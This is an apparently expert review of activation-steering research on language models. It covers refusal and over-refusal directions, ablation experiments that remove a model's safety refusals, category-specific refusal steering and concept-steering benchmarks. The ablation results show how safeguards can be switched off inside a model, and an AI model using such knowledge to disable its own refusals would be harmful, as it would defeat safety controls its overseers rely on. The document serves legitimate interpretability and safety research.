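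The paper describes the over-refusal direction as a contrast between the unsafe requests in XSTest and the harmless requests that look like them. The direction may therefore capture the difference between real and apparent danger, not what happens when a model refuses by mistake. In a separate check, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that a model had refused with harmless prompts that it had answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for harmful refusals. It was also less stable. Versions from two different sources had a cosine of about 0.15 with each other, so there may be no single direction for mistaken refusals.

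### What cosine similarity does and does not show

Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, but the subtraction can produce this value even if the refusal directions share no "refusal" component.

If the centroids for two kinds of refusal, A and B, and the centroid for harmless prompts, N, are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The vectors A − N and B − N then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if A and B have no more in common with each other than either has with N. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, from WildGuardMix, so similarities around 0.5 are weak evidence of a component shared by different kinds of refusal.

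The choice of datasets probably matters too. The CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench directions were computed by comparing prompts from one dataset with harmless prompts from another, so they include any difference in style between the datasets. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions were each computed within one dataset. The four non-safety CoCoNot directions have cosines of 0.33 to 0.67 with the SORRY-Bench directions, but only −0.06 to 0.31 with the WildGuardMix and XSTest ones. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the prompts' sources, but not all of it can, since the CoCoNot safety set groups with the other safety sets rather than with the rest of CoCoNot.

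Even an accurate measurement of the angle between two directions would not show how they affect behaviour. In the earlier toy model, the first coordinate determines whether the model refuses. Suppose the second now determines how much of the reply is about harm, and we add a third that determines how much is about inability. If the safety direction is (1, 1, 0) and the inability direction is (1, 0, 1), their cosine is only 0.5. Yet adding either one raises the first coordinate by the same amount, so they produce refusals equally well, and the refusals differ only in wording.

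Conversely, two vectors that look nearly identical may have quite different effects if a later layer uses the part in which they differ. For example, when two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.92, each has a component at right angles to the other that is about 40% of its length.

### One trade-off for every direction

Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations on 200 test prompts, half of which deserved a refusal and half of which were harmless. The prompts were chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each half. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that deserved it and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction was used. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete questions, which raised Llama's two rates only to 65% and 70% and left Qwen's nearly unchanged at 50% and 47%.

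I would not conclude much from agreement at this strength, though, because once a model refuses nearly everything, the directions can hardly differ in effect.

Weaker steering is more informative. At a strength of 30 in Gemma, against 100 in the main test, all the directions produced refusal of 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts. Over-refusal was 38% to 40% with the four non-safety directions and 56% to 82% with the others. The directions therefore differ in how much they do at a given strength. But they line up once the effects are matched: the humanizing direction at strength 60 gave 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal, and the crime direction at strength 30 gave 98% and 66%. (Even the weakest steering in this sweep shows less over-refusal than the stated 50% for the unsteered model, so the figures are safer for comparing directions than for measuring change.)

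A linear readout would behave in just this way. Suppose that the model refuses whenever w·x is above a threshold t. If the same vector αr is added to every prompt's activation, the condition becomes

w·x + α(w·r) > t, or equivalently w·x > t − α(w·r)

Steering then amounts to lowering the threshold for refusal. The prompts keep their order, so every direction makes the model refuse the same harmless prompts in the same sequence. The direction only determines how much a given steering strength lowers the threshold. Real models are not entirely linear, but this would explain why the directions share one trade-off and need different strengths. It also suggests that adding the same direction to every prompt cannot make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

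### What remains after ablation

Ablation separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on requests that it normally refuses, 47 from each set. Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the requests in the safety and over-refusal sets. It still refused 34% to 45% in the four non-safety CoCoNot sets. The corresponding ranges were 11% to 49% in Llama and 15% to 47% in Qwen, but those models received the prompts that Gemma had refused, so it is unclear how many they would have refused without the ablation. The paper also reports almost no over-refusal after ablation, which is unsurprising because Gemma already answered the harmless prompts.

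More than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals thus disappeared along with the safety refusals. The three-coordinate model can reproduce this partial loss. In it, a safety refusal has the activation (4, 4, 0) and an inability refusal has (4, 0, 4). Ablating the safety direction moves the safety refusal to (0, 0, 0) and the inability refusal to (2, −2, 4). The inability refusal loses half of its refusal coordinate, so whether it survives depends on how far above the threshold that coordinate started.

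When Joad and colleagues ablated the 11 directions one at a time in Gemma, none removed more than about 14% of the refusals in a mixed pool of prompts. Nearly every direction could cause refusal on its own, but Gemma hardly depended on any one of them. The direction from the WildGuardMix safety set removed under 2%, so the much more effective safety direction in the earlier test presumably came from other prompts. Such results evidently depend a good deal on the examples used to find a direction.

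### Whether the model refuses and how

The directions differ most in the wording they produce. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the humanizing direction made it reply that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. Steering it along the direction for incomplete questions made it reply that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues used a language model to sort such replies by the reason given, with 25 harmful prompts per direction. The table shows the most common result for each of five directions and its share of the replies.

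| Direction added | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing requests | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported requests | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Indeterminate questions | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete questions | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Help with crimes | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |

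In Gemma, the direction largely determines the reason the model gives for refusing. In Llama, two of the non-safety directions mostly led the model to talk about safety, perhaps because the prompts were harmful and the model already strongly tended to reply that way. The directions also control the style of refusal, but much less uniformly than they control whether the model refuses.

Sparse autoencoders suggest a possible explanation for both findings. Features shared across kinds of refusal may determine whether the model refuses, while features specific to one kind affect how it replies. For each set of prompts, Joad and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Some top features recurred across the sets, such as one for requests to produce harmful content. Others were specific to one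 kind of refusal, such as features for harassment, drawing pictures or exact predictions of the future. Steering with the average of a set's top ten features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had much weaker effects.

The reported size of the shared core is doubtful. The paper reports that 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. But its own comparisons of pairs of lists show overlaps as low as 731, which is impossible if all 11 lists share at least 878 features. The lists are also very long. Only about 91 features are active at a time in the layer-20 autoencoder, so the lower ranks may consist largely of features that hardly respond to either kind of prompt, and those would match across lists without indicating a shared core. The features that recur in the top ten are better evidence, but one of them was labeled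 "public-harm communications" on the combined data and "unsupported modality request" on CoCoNot, so it is unclear what such a feature represents.

### Changing the register of a refusal

A cleaner way to study wording is to steer the model on prompts it already refuses and check whether only the style changes. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, did this with Gemma 2 9B. Their "self-reference" prompts asked for things like the model's hidden instructions, and the model usually refused by talking about itself as a language model. They computed one direction from harmful minus neutral prompts and another from self-reference minus neutral prompts, with ten prompts of each kind. Then they added each direction while the model responded to the other kind of prompt, and counted telltale phrases per 100 tokens. A steering strength of 1 equals the average gap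 between the two sets of prompts along the direction.

| Strength | Harm phrases in replies to self-reference prompts | Self-reference phrases in replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 | 2.75 |
| Random direction | 1.13 to 2.16 | 0.22 |

With the harm direction added, the model still refused more than 80% of the self-reference prompts, but now on the grounds that the information could hurt someone. Five of the ten replies contained no harm phrases without steering, while every reply had at least 3.8 per 100 tokens at strength 2. Random directions of the same size had no such effect, so disturbing the activation isn't enough to cause the change. Part of the rise comes from stock refusal wording, because the list of harm phrases includes "I cannot provide". In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the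 rate of harm phrases rose from 1.72 to 6.37 at strength 1, then fell at higher strengths.

Khindkar and Povarova also stress an asymmetry between the two directions, which they put at about tenfold, but the table supports a smaller one. The rates rose by 7.82 and 2.54, a ratio of about three. Relative to their starting rates, the self-reference phrases increased more (13 times, against 4). The two lists of phrases also differ in length and content, so the rates are not directly comparable.

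Their ablation experiment shows how much the answer can depend on the measure. They removed autoencoder features associated with one kind of prompt at a time. By a phrase-based count, refusals fell from 100% to 55% for harmful prompts and from 100% to 35% for self-reference prompts, with little effect on the other kind in either case. The order reversed when a language model rated how far each reply complied. Those ratings changed clearly for harmful prompts but only slightly for self-reference prompts, and the slight change could be due to chance. Most of the lost self-reference refusals had become deflections, which neither explicitly refused nor answered.

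### Steering by category after fine-tuning

Joad and colleagues found that refusal and over-refusal rise together. Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* that steering can raise one while lowering the other. They used a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to begin each reply with a special token. One token marks a normal answer, and five others mark the CoCoNot kinds of refusal: incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported, humanizing and unsafe.

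For each kind, they appended its token to the matching prompts and the answer token to harmless ones, and took the difference in means at those tokens in layer 18. They kept the 200 largest of the vector's 4,096 numbers and scaled the result to length 1. During use, two decisions come before any steering:

- A linear classifier reads the prompt's activation and predicts whether the model should decline. If so, the vector pushes towards refusal, and otherwise away from it.
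- The refusal token that the model considers most likely determines which of the five vectors to use.

An alternative version replaces the five vectors with one. It first rescales activation space so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction, which keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating. It also converts the five category vectors into five perpendicular ones. It then learns a vector s = U(Vᵀz), where U and V are matrices whose columns start as these five vectors, and z is a vector that starts with random values. Training makes refusal tokens more likely on harmful prompts and keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original. Alagharu and colleagues call this a low-rank combination, but since training can change U freely, the final vector need not be a combination of the five it started from.

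| Measure | No steering | Category vectors | Low-rank vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, published average | 17.08% | 3.38% | 8.15% |
| Refusal of harmful prompts, published average | 65.21% | 79.38% | 78.07% |
| Over-refusal, plain mean of 5 benchmarks | 15.6% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Refusal of harmful prompts, plain mean of 9 benchmarks | 76.2% | 86.9% | 85.9% |

The paper gives the improvements as 13.70% and 14.17% for the category vectors and 8.93% and 12.86% for the low-rank vector, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the category vectors cut over-refusals by about 80% and raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 22%. The published averages differ from the unweighted means across benchmarks, apparently because larger benchmarks count for more. With equal weights, the category vectors' gains are 12.9 and 10.7 points.

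Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. One of the largest gains was on adversarially worded harmful prompts, where refusal rose from 20.5% to 44.6%. But the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct refuses 77.4% of these prompts without steering, so the method was partly repairing a weakness of the fine-tuned model.

The two studies are compatible because the threshold argument applies when every prompt receives the same push. Here the classifier reverses the push for prompts it classifies as harmless, so prompts can change order and both error rates can fall. On validation data, the classifier flagged 96.9% of the prompts that the model should decline and only 2.1% of the harmless ones. Much of the improvement may come from this classifier rather than from having five directions. Comparing the five vectors with a single ordinary refusal direction under the same classifier would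 settle this, but Alagharu and colleagues did not run that test. The closest comparison is with their low-rank vector, which nearly matched the category vectors on harmful prompts but not on over-refusal. They don't specify whether the classifier also controlled the sign of that vector.

Another difference is that the model was fine-tuned to use category tokens. The activations for the five kinds of refusal formed tighter clusters in the fine-tuned model than in the original Llama 3 8B, and the cosine similarities between the two models' category vectors were only −0.01 to 0.12. Alagharu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning created the category directions. That is plausible, but low similarity was likely in any case because they read the activations at the category tokens, which the original model had never learned to use. The low-rank vector also had much smaller effects in other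 models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, it lowered over-refusal by 1.45 points and raised refusal of harmful prompts by 0.66 points.

Finally, Alagharu and colleagues scored only whether the model refused, not whether it gave the intended kind of refusal. Their results show better decisions about when to refuse. The evidence that a direction can select the kind of refusal comes from the studies by Joad and colleagues and by Khindkar and Povarova, both of which steered without a classifier.

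### Refusing with an alternative

A refusal can also come with an explanation and a safer suggestion. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) steer this separately from refusal itself. Their refusal vector is the difference in means between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. Because both sets are harmful, the vector should contain less about harm itself than the usual contrast does. To get a second, "alternative" vector, they had the model refuse the same harmful requests once curtly and once with a reason and a safe alternative, and subtracted the means. They then removed the part of this vector that lies along the refusal vector.

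The method steers only if the prompt's activation has a positive cosine similarity with the refusal vector, averaged over all layers. As the reply grows, steering toward refusal weakens and steering toward a constructive alternative strengthens. At token i of a maximum of T, the refusal strength is its starting value times 1 − √(i/T), and the alternative strength is its starting value times 1 + √(i/T). In Llama 3.1 8B, the starting values were 1.5 and 1.0, with T = 512. At token 128, √(i/T) is 0.5, so the strengths are 0.75 and 1.5.

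On four benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of Llama's replies that contained a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems stayed within half a point of the original, which suggests that the method rarely interfered with harmless requests. The share was 23.0% with the refusal vector alone and 50.0% with the alternative vector alone, so both vectors contributed to the increase.

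However, among replies that offered an alternative, the unsafe share rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Such replies also became three times as common, so unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. The early push towards refusal did help, since a quarter of the alternatives were unsafe with the alternative vector alone. Qwen2.5 7B already offered safe alternatives in 84.3% of its replies, and the method lowered this slightly to 83.1%.

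## One vector per target, from broad topics to exact wording

The simplest way to steer among many values is to give each value its own vector. The refusal studies did this for up to 11 kinds of refusal. Benchmarks have since tested it on hundreds of unrelated targets, from general moods to single words. Their results show which targets a single vector can steer a model toward and how much work it takes to find that vector.

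### AxBench and its scoring

Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench in 2025 to compare steering methods on a shared set of concepts. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and its test prompts from AlpacaEval, a general collection of instructions. The prompts weren't chosen to suit the concepts, so a steered model often has to work its concept into an answer about something else.

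Another language model acts as judge. It rates each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply rated 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two criteria gets a score of 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. If the concept rating drops to 0, the score drops to 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by leaving the text almost unchanged, or by forcing the concept in so strongly that the text becomes incoherent.

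On this measure, prompting usually beats steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 AxBench concepts with ten instructions each. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.17 without steering, 0.48 with a difference-in-means vector and 1.03 with a short prompt telling it to incorporate the concept. Since the model can produce these concepts when prompted, the low steering score reflects a problem with the vector or with how it is applied.

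### From intention to exact wording

A method that can steer towards a broad target may still fail at a precise one, and AxBench doesn't sort its concepts by how specific they are. Xu and colleagues therefore built SteerEval, which specifies targets at three levels. L1 states what to express, L2 how to express it, and L3 the exact wording that must appear. Their example of redundancy goes through the levels like this:

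| Level | Target | Text without it | Text with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Increase redundancy | Concise phrasing | Elaborative repetition |
| L2 | Paraphrase immediately | One expression of each idea | A restatement in other words |
| L3 | Use "(i.e.," to paraphrase | No "(i.e.," | Contains "(i.e.," |

In the same way, high enthusiasm at L1 becomes celebratory emphasis at L2 and the word "hooray" at L3. The main benchmark has eight concepts per level in each of three domains (language features, sentiment and personality), 72 in all. A language model wrote the questions and two answers to each, one that matches the concept and one that doesn't, keeping the wording of the two as close as possible. It also rewrote the questions so they would not hint at the concept, and people checked the data.

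Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors made with PCA, difference in means, and RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. They also tried prompts with no examples and with three. A judge model gave the same three kinds of rating as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings, averaged here over the three domains and over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

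| Method | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

With the difference in means, performance hardly changes between L1 and L2 and then drops sharply at L3, although Xu and colleagues describe performance as degrading as targets become finer. Steering is about as good as a prompt without examples at L1 and somewhat worse at L2. At L3, only RePS does much better than no steering. Xu and colleagues think the gap between steering and prompting at the finer levels helps explain why prompting often beats steering on AxBench.

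Increasing the steering strength doesn't fix the poor results at L3. Xu and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose the best strength for each vector. Across the three models, they chose a strength of 1 for 56 of the 72 difference-in-means vectors at L3, the lowest strength chosen for any vector. The scores near zero thus come from models that were barely steered, presumably because stronger steering didn't help. RePS steered more strongly but damaged the text. On the L3 personality targets in Qwen, it raised the concept rating only from 0.06 to 0.82, while instruction-following fell from 4.00 to 3.15 and fluency from 3.79 to 3.00.

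One likely reason is that steering adds the same vector at every token, while a reply needs "hooray" only once, in a suitable place. If the vector is too weak to make "hooray" the most likely next word anywhere, the word never appears. If it is strong enough to do so in many places, the model repeats the word. A vector for enthusiasm avoids this problem because a whole reply can be enthusiastic. A prompt can specify the exact word, and the model can write it just once. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it.

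Broad targets can also be hard. In another domain, reasoning patterns such as deducing conclusions strictly from stated premises, the difference in means scored only 1.50 to 2.04 at L1, depending on the model, while prompts without examples scored 3.08 to 3.43.

The judge probably didn't cause the collapse. Its concept ratings agreed best with human ratings at L3, with a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.81 at L1. This is expected, since it is easy to check whether a word is present. A more serious limitation is that Xu and colleagues steered each model at a single fixed layer, which may suit some concepts better than others.

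### The cost of finding one good vector

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that studies with a fixed layer confuse whether a good vector exists with whether anyone has found the right settings for it. They treat rank-1 steering, which adds a single vector at a single layer, as a search over layers and strengths with a limited number of trials. In each trial, they steer the model on 100 questions and have a judge rate the replies.

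Their 20 concepts include personality traits, styles and recurring topics. For each one, a language model wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions. Combining these with 100 questions gives 500 difference vectors per layer. Robertson and colleagues scale each of them to length 1 and calculate two averages at the last token of the prompt:

- A, the alignment, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of difference vectors.
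- γ is the average over only those pairs that share a question.

The concept's granularity is the ratio G = γ / A, averaged over layers. (SteerEval uses the word differently, to mean how specific a target is.) When G is above 1, the instructions give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question.

In an invented case with two questions and two pairs of instructions, both difference vectors for the first question are (1, 0), and both for the second are (0, 1). Two of the six possible pairs of vectors share a question and have a cosine of 1, while the other four have a cosine of 0. So γ = 1, A = 1/3 and G = 3. The mean of the four vectors is (0.5, 0.5), which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1.

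This average is a compromise between the directions that suit each question. If two questions have directions at right angles, moving an activation by 1 in the direction that suits one of them requires adding the average vector at strength 1.41, which also moves the activation by 1 in the direction that suits the other. With nine directions all at right angles, the required strength is 3 and the unwanted sideways movement is 2.8. The concept therefore needs a higher strength to appear, and the larger sideways movement disturbs the text more. This narrows the range of strengths that work, and a search has to find that range at a suitable layer.

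The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B. Utility is the arithmetic mean of a concept score and a coherence score, each from 0 to 100. The steering column gives the best result from the whole search, and the prompting column gives the average over the five instructions that ask for the concept.

| Concept | Granularity | Best steering utility | Average prompting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 0.73 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
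| Cryptographic | 0.74 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Anthropomorphic | 0.78 | 90.5 | 88.2 |
| Apathetic | 0.82 | 74.2 | 63.7 |
| Professional | 0.83 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Hedging | 0.83 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Maritime | 0.88 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| Moralizing | 0.95 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| Sycophantic | 0.97 | 84.8 | 77.6 |
| Culinary | 0.99 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Google | 1.00 | 90.3 | 92.2 |
| Self-deprecating | 1.01 | 76.2 | 68.4 |
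| Humorous | 1.01 | 86.6 | 83.9 |
| Evil | 1.02 | 79.8 | 85.6 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.06 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| Economic | 1.07 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| Darkness | 1.09 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| Graphical | 1.11 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Numerical | 1.15 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| Media | 1.18 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

These scores look better than the AxBench ones partly because the formula is different. A perfectly coherent reply with no trace of the concept gets a utility of 50, but would get 0 under AxBench's harmonic mean. Steering beats the average prompt on ten of the 20 concepts, but the search picked its settings on the same questions that produced the final score. The best of the five prompts was also picked on those questions, and steering beats it on only three concepts (sycophantic, humorous and numerical), by less than a point each.

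Still, one vector reached 81.9 on the Golden Gate Bridge, a very narrow topic. Together with the SteerEval results, this suggests that a single vector can steer a model well to a narrow topic, and that the difficulty lies in exact wording. This is encouraging for a categorical concept such as animals, because writing about penguins only requires steering the topic.

Granularity predicts steering quality only moderately. Its correlation with the best utility is −0.46 across the 20 concepts and three models. For the 20 Gemma concepts above, the rank correlation is about −0.38, which could easily arise by chance with so few concepts. Apathetic and self-deprecating replies have the two lowest utilities, though their granularity is middling. Prompting also does badly on them, because the judge gives such replies coherence scores below 50 on average. A better vector would not resolve this conflict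 between the concept and the measure.

Half of the Gemma concepts have a granularity below 1, meaning their direction changes more with the instructions than with the question. The direction therefore rotates much less across questions here than in the invented example. But in a separate analysis of all the models and concepts, Robertson and colleagues attribute 42% of the variation in direction to the question, 16% to the instructions and 42% to particular combinations of the two.

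Granularity also correlates, at 0.44, with the number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best utility found. To reduce that number, Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, which they can calculate before steering. The average number of trials fell from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best utility hardly changed on average. But steering became noticeably worse on 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, by up to 10.8 points.

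When every value needs its own vector, the work grows with the number of values. A full search of 50 trials generates 5,000 replies, so 50 animals would require 250,000, and each reply also needs ratings from a judge. None of this work is shared between animals, even similar ones such as penguins and ostriches.

Some of the difficulty comes from poor averaging, which is easier to fix. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a few of the difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest and dominated the mean. Scaling them all to the same length before averaging raised the utility by 6.5 points. Rotation is harder to remove. On eight concepts, giving less weight to inconsistent instructions changed the utility by only 0.1 points. Steering along the main direction of variation between questions lowered it by 18.8 points, because that direction was nearly perpendicular to the concept. Robertson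 and colleagues conclude that no way of constructing a single vector can overcome the effect of the question. That conclusion is broader than their experiments support, because they tested only a few ways of combining the same difference vectors and no method that trains a vector on the model's output, as RePS does.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* makes a related argument about individual inputs. For each input, the ideal push leads from its current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A shared steering vector deviates sideways from this push, which may strengthen either the concept or its competitors. Knowing the ideal push is enough to calculate the size of the deviation, but not whether it helps, because that depends on which mixture of concepts makes up the push, and many mixtures can add up to the same push.

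### Using other concepts to clean a vector

To filter out unwanted content, such as a topic that happens to be common in the examples, Xenos and colleagues compare the target concept with the others in the dataset. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, has three steps:

1. Average the centroids of all the concepts to get a grand mean μ_G, and subtract it from the target's centroid: δ = μ_t − μ_G.
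2. Find the k directions, all at right angles, along which the target's activations lie far from the grand mean while those of the other concepts stay close to it.
3. Keep only the part of δ that lies in the subspace spanned by these directions, and use it as the steering vector.

The second step scores each direction w by the mean squared projection of the target's activations onto w, measured from the grand mean, minus r times the same quantity averaged over the other concepts. For example, if r = 1, a direction with a mean squared projection of 5 for the target and 1 for the others scores 4, while a direction that represents a topic, with 10 for the target and 12 for the others, scores −2. Given these two candidates and k = 1, the method keeps only the first, even though the target's activations spread further along the second. A standard matrix calculation finds the best directions without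 any training.

Despite the subspace, the result is still one vector per concept. The subspace only acts as a filter.

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by deliberately confounding the concept with topic. For ten AxBench concepts, they took about 90% of the examples from a single group of related topics. The unfiltered vector δ then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector, computed without topic labels, had a cosine similarity of 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, 88% of its score on balanced data.

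On the main set of 50 concepts, the method scored 0.84 in Gemma, against 0.48 for the difference in means and 0.53 for the best of the other steering methods. This closes about two thirds of the gap between the difference in means and prompting, which scored 1.03. In Llama, the method scored 0.78 and prompting scored 0.97. Some of the gain comes from choosing k and r separately for each concept, but the method still scored 0.70 in Gemma with the same values for every concept. In a study with 23 human raters, people ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the judge model did.

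Prompting may have an advantage only on topics, since the filtered vectors scored higher than prompts on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions in all three models. That advantage may also shrink over a long conversation. Over 20 turns with five AxBench concepts in Qwen3 8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vectors, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the ordinary difference in means. Many replies in the last group got stuck in repetition.

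The filter needs few other concepts. In a test on 20 concepts, the average score was 0.811 when each was compared with 10 others, 0.814 with 20, and lower with 50. For a categorical concept, which concepts are used for comparison probably matters more than how many. If penguins are compared only with other birds, the subtraction largely cancels what birds have in common, and the penguin vector will mostly contain what sets penguins apart. If they are compared with unrelated topics, the vector will also contain much of what penguins share with other birds.

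### Models with built-in concept directions

These methods all look for directions in models that weren't trained to have them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to have a direction for each concept. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then used an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

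The concepts enter the model between its last transformer layer and the matrix that scores the possible next tokens. In simplified form, the vector that reaches this matrix is

h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ + u

where eᵢ is the direction for concept i, cᵢ is how strongly the concept is present, and u is everything that the library doesn't capture. If token y has the weight vector w_y, its score is

w_y·h = c₁(w_y·e₁) + … + cₙ(w_y·eₙ) + w_y·u

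Each concept therefore contributes separately to the score of each token. Raising cᵢ by 1 changes the score of y by exactly w_y·eᵢ, so steering doesn't require searching for a layer or estimating a direction from examples. In an ordinary model, later layers can transform a steering vector in ways that are hard to predict.

The design seems to reduce capability only slightly. The concept module takes up 4% of the parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In experiments with smaller models, the overhead of adding concepts stayed roughly constant with scale, and the models predicted the concepts more accurately as they grew.

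Coverage is still a problem with built-in directions. A value missing from the library has no direction of its own. The scores are also linear in cᵢ, so the straight-line argument from the three-animal example applies to each next token. As cᵢ grows, the tokens with the largest w_y·eᵢ end up with the highest scores. Turning up a concept for birds could therefore produce the same few birds repeatedly, even though the model has a direction built to represent birds.

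## Animal categories as polytopes

Steering a model toward a concept can raise the scores of a few of the concept's words faster than the rest. Park and colleagues rule this out by defining a vector as representing "animal" only if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing their relative probabilities. From this requirement they derive the polytope form of a categorical concept and the angles between a concept and its subcategories.

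The theory covers only the model's last step, which gives each token y the score g(y)·x, where x is the final activation and g(y) is the token's vector in the output matrix, also called its unembedding. A concept here is a set of single tokens, so "animal" means the tokens that name animals.

### Why "animal" needs a vector with a length

Gender has natural word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", and the difference between their vectors gives a direction. "Animal" has no such pairs, because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. One could contrast animals with plants or furniture, but each contrast would give a different direction.

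Park and colleagues use the balance requirement instead. Adding a vector u to the activation changes the logarithm of P(dog)/P(cat) by

u·(g(dog) − g(cat))

If the balance is to stay the same, this must be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with u. The argument applies to any two animal words, and also to any two words that don't name animals. Adding one fixed vector to all the token vectors never changes the model's probabilities, so one can shift them until the shared value for non-animals is zero. With u scaled to length 1, that leaves

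u·g(y) = b if y names an animal, and 0 if it doesn't

Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" as ℓ = bu, where the number b sets its length. Every animal word then projects exactly onto the vector's tip, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". In a trained model, they expect the projections only to cluster around b for animal words and 0 for other words.

Subtracting one concept from another requires the lengths of their vectors as well as their directions. Suppose "mammal" points along (1, 0) and "bird" along (0, 1). If both vectors have length 1, "bird" minus "mammal" points halfway between "bird" and the opposite of "mammal". If the bird vector is ten times as long, the difference points almost entirely along "bird". Once the lengths are fixed, so is the difference vector, which shifts the balance from mammals to birds.

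### Corners and right angles

The corners of a categorical concept's polytope are the vectors of the concept's values. The definition allows any list of values, even dog, sandwich and running.

The polytope is a simplex if the model can also give the values any set of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, moving along it could not make fish more likely without also changing the ratio of mammals to birds. If the three vectors form a triangle, the model can be moved towards the fish corner at a right angle to the opposite side, which makes fish more likely and keeps that ratio the same. The same reasoning applies to any number of values.

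An invented example in three dimensions shows how the vectors fit together. Let the vectors be (2, 0, 0) for animal, (2, 2, 0) for mammal and (2, 0, 2) for bird. The table gives their dot products with three kinds of token vector. (Real words would also differ from one another in other coordinates.)

| Token vector | Animal | Mammal | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal word (2, 2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
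| Bird word (2, −2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Any other word (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises the scores of both mammal and bird words by 4, so the balance between them stays the same. The step from animal to mammal is (2, 2, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0). Adding this step raises the scores of mammal words by 4, lowers the scores of bird words by 4 and doesn't change the scores of other words, so it only shifts the balance between mammal and bird words.

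This step is perpendicular to the animal vector, and the theory predicts that it always will be. The step changes the balance between mammals and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change that balance, but it would if the two vectors shared a component. For the same reason, the step from mammal to bird, (0, −2, 2), is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues call this hierarchical orthogonality. Further down the tree, the step from mammal to dog should be perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal.

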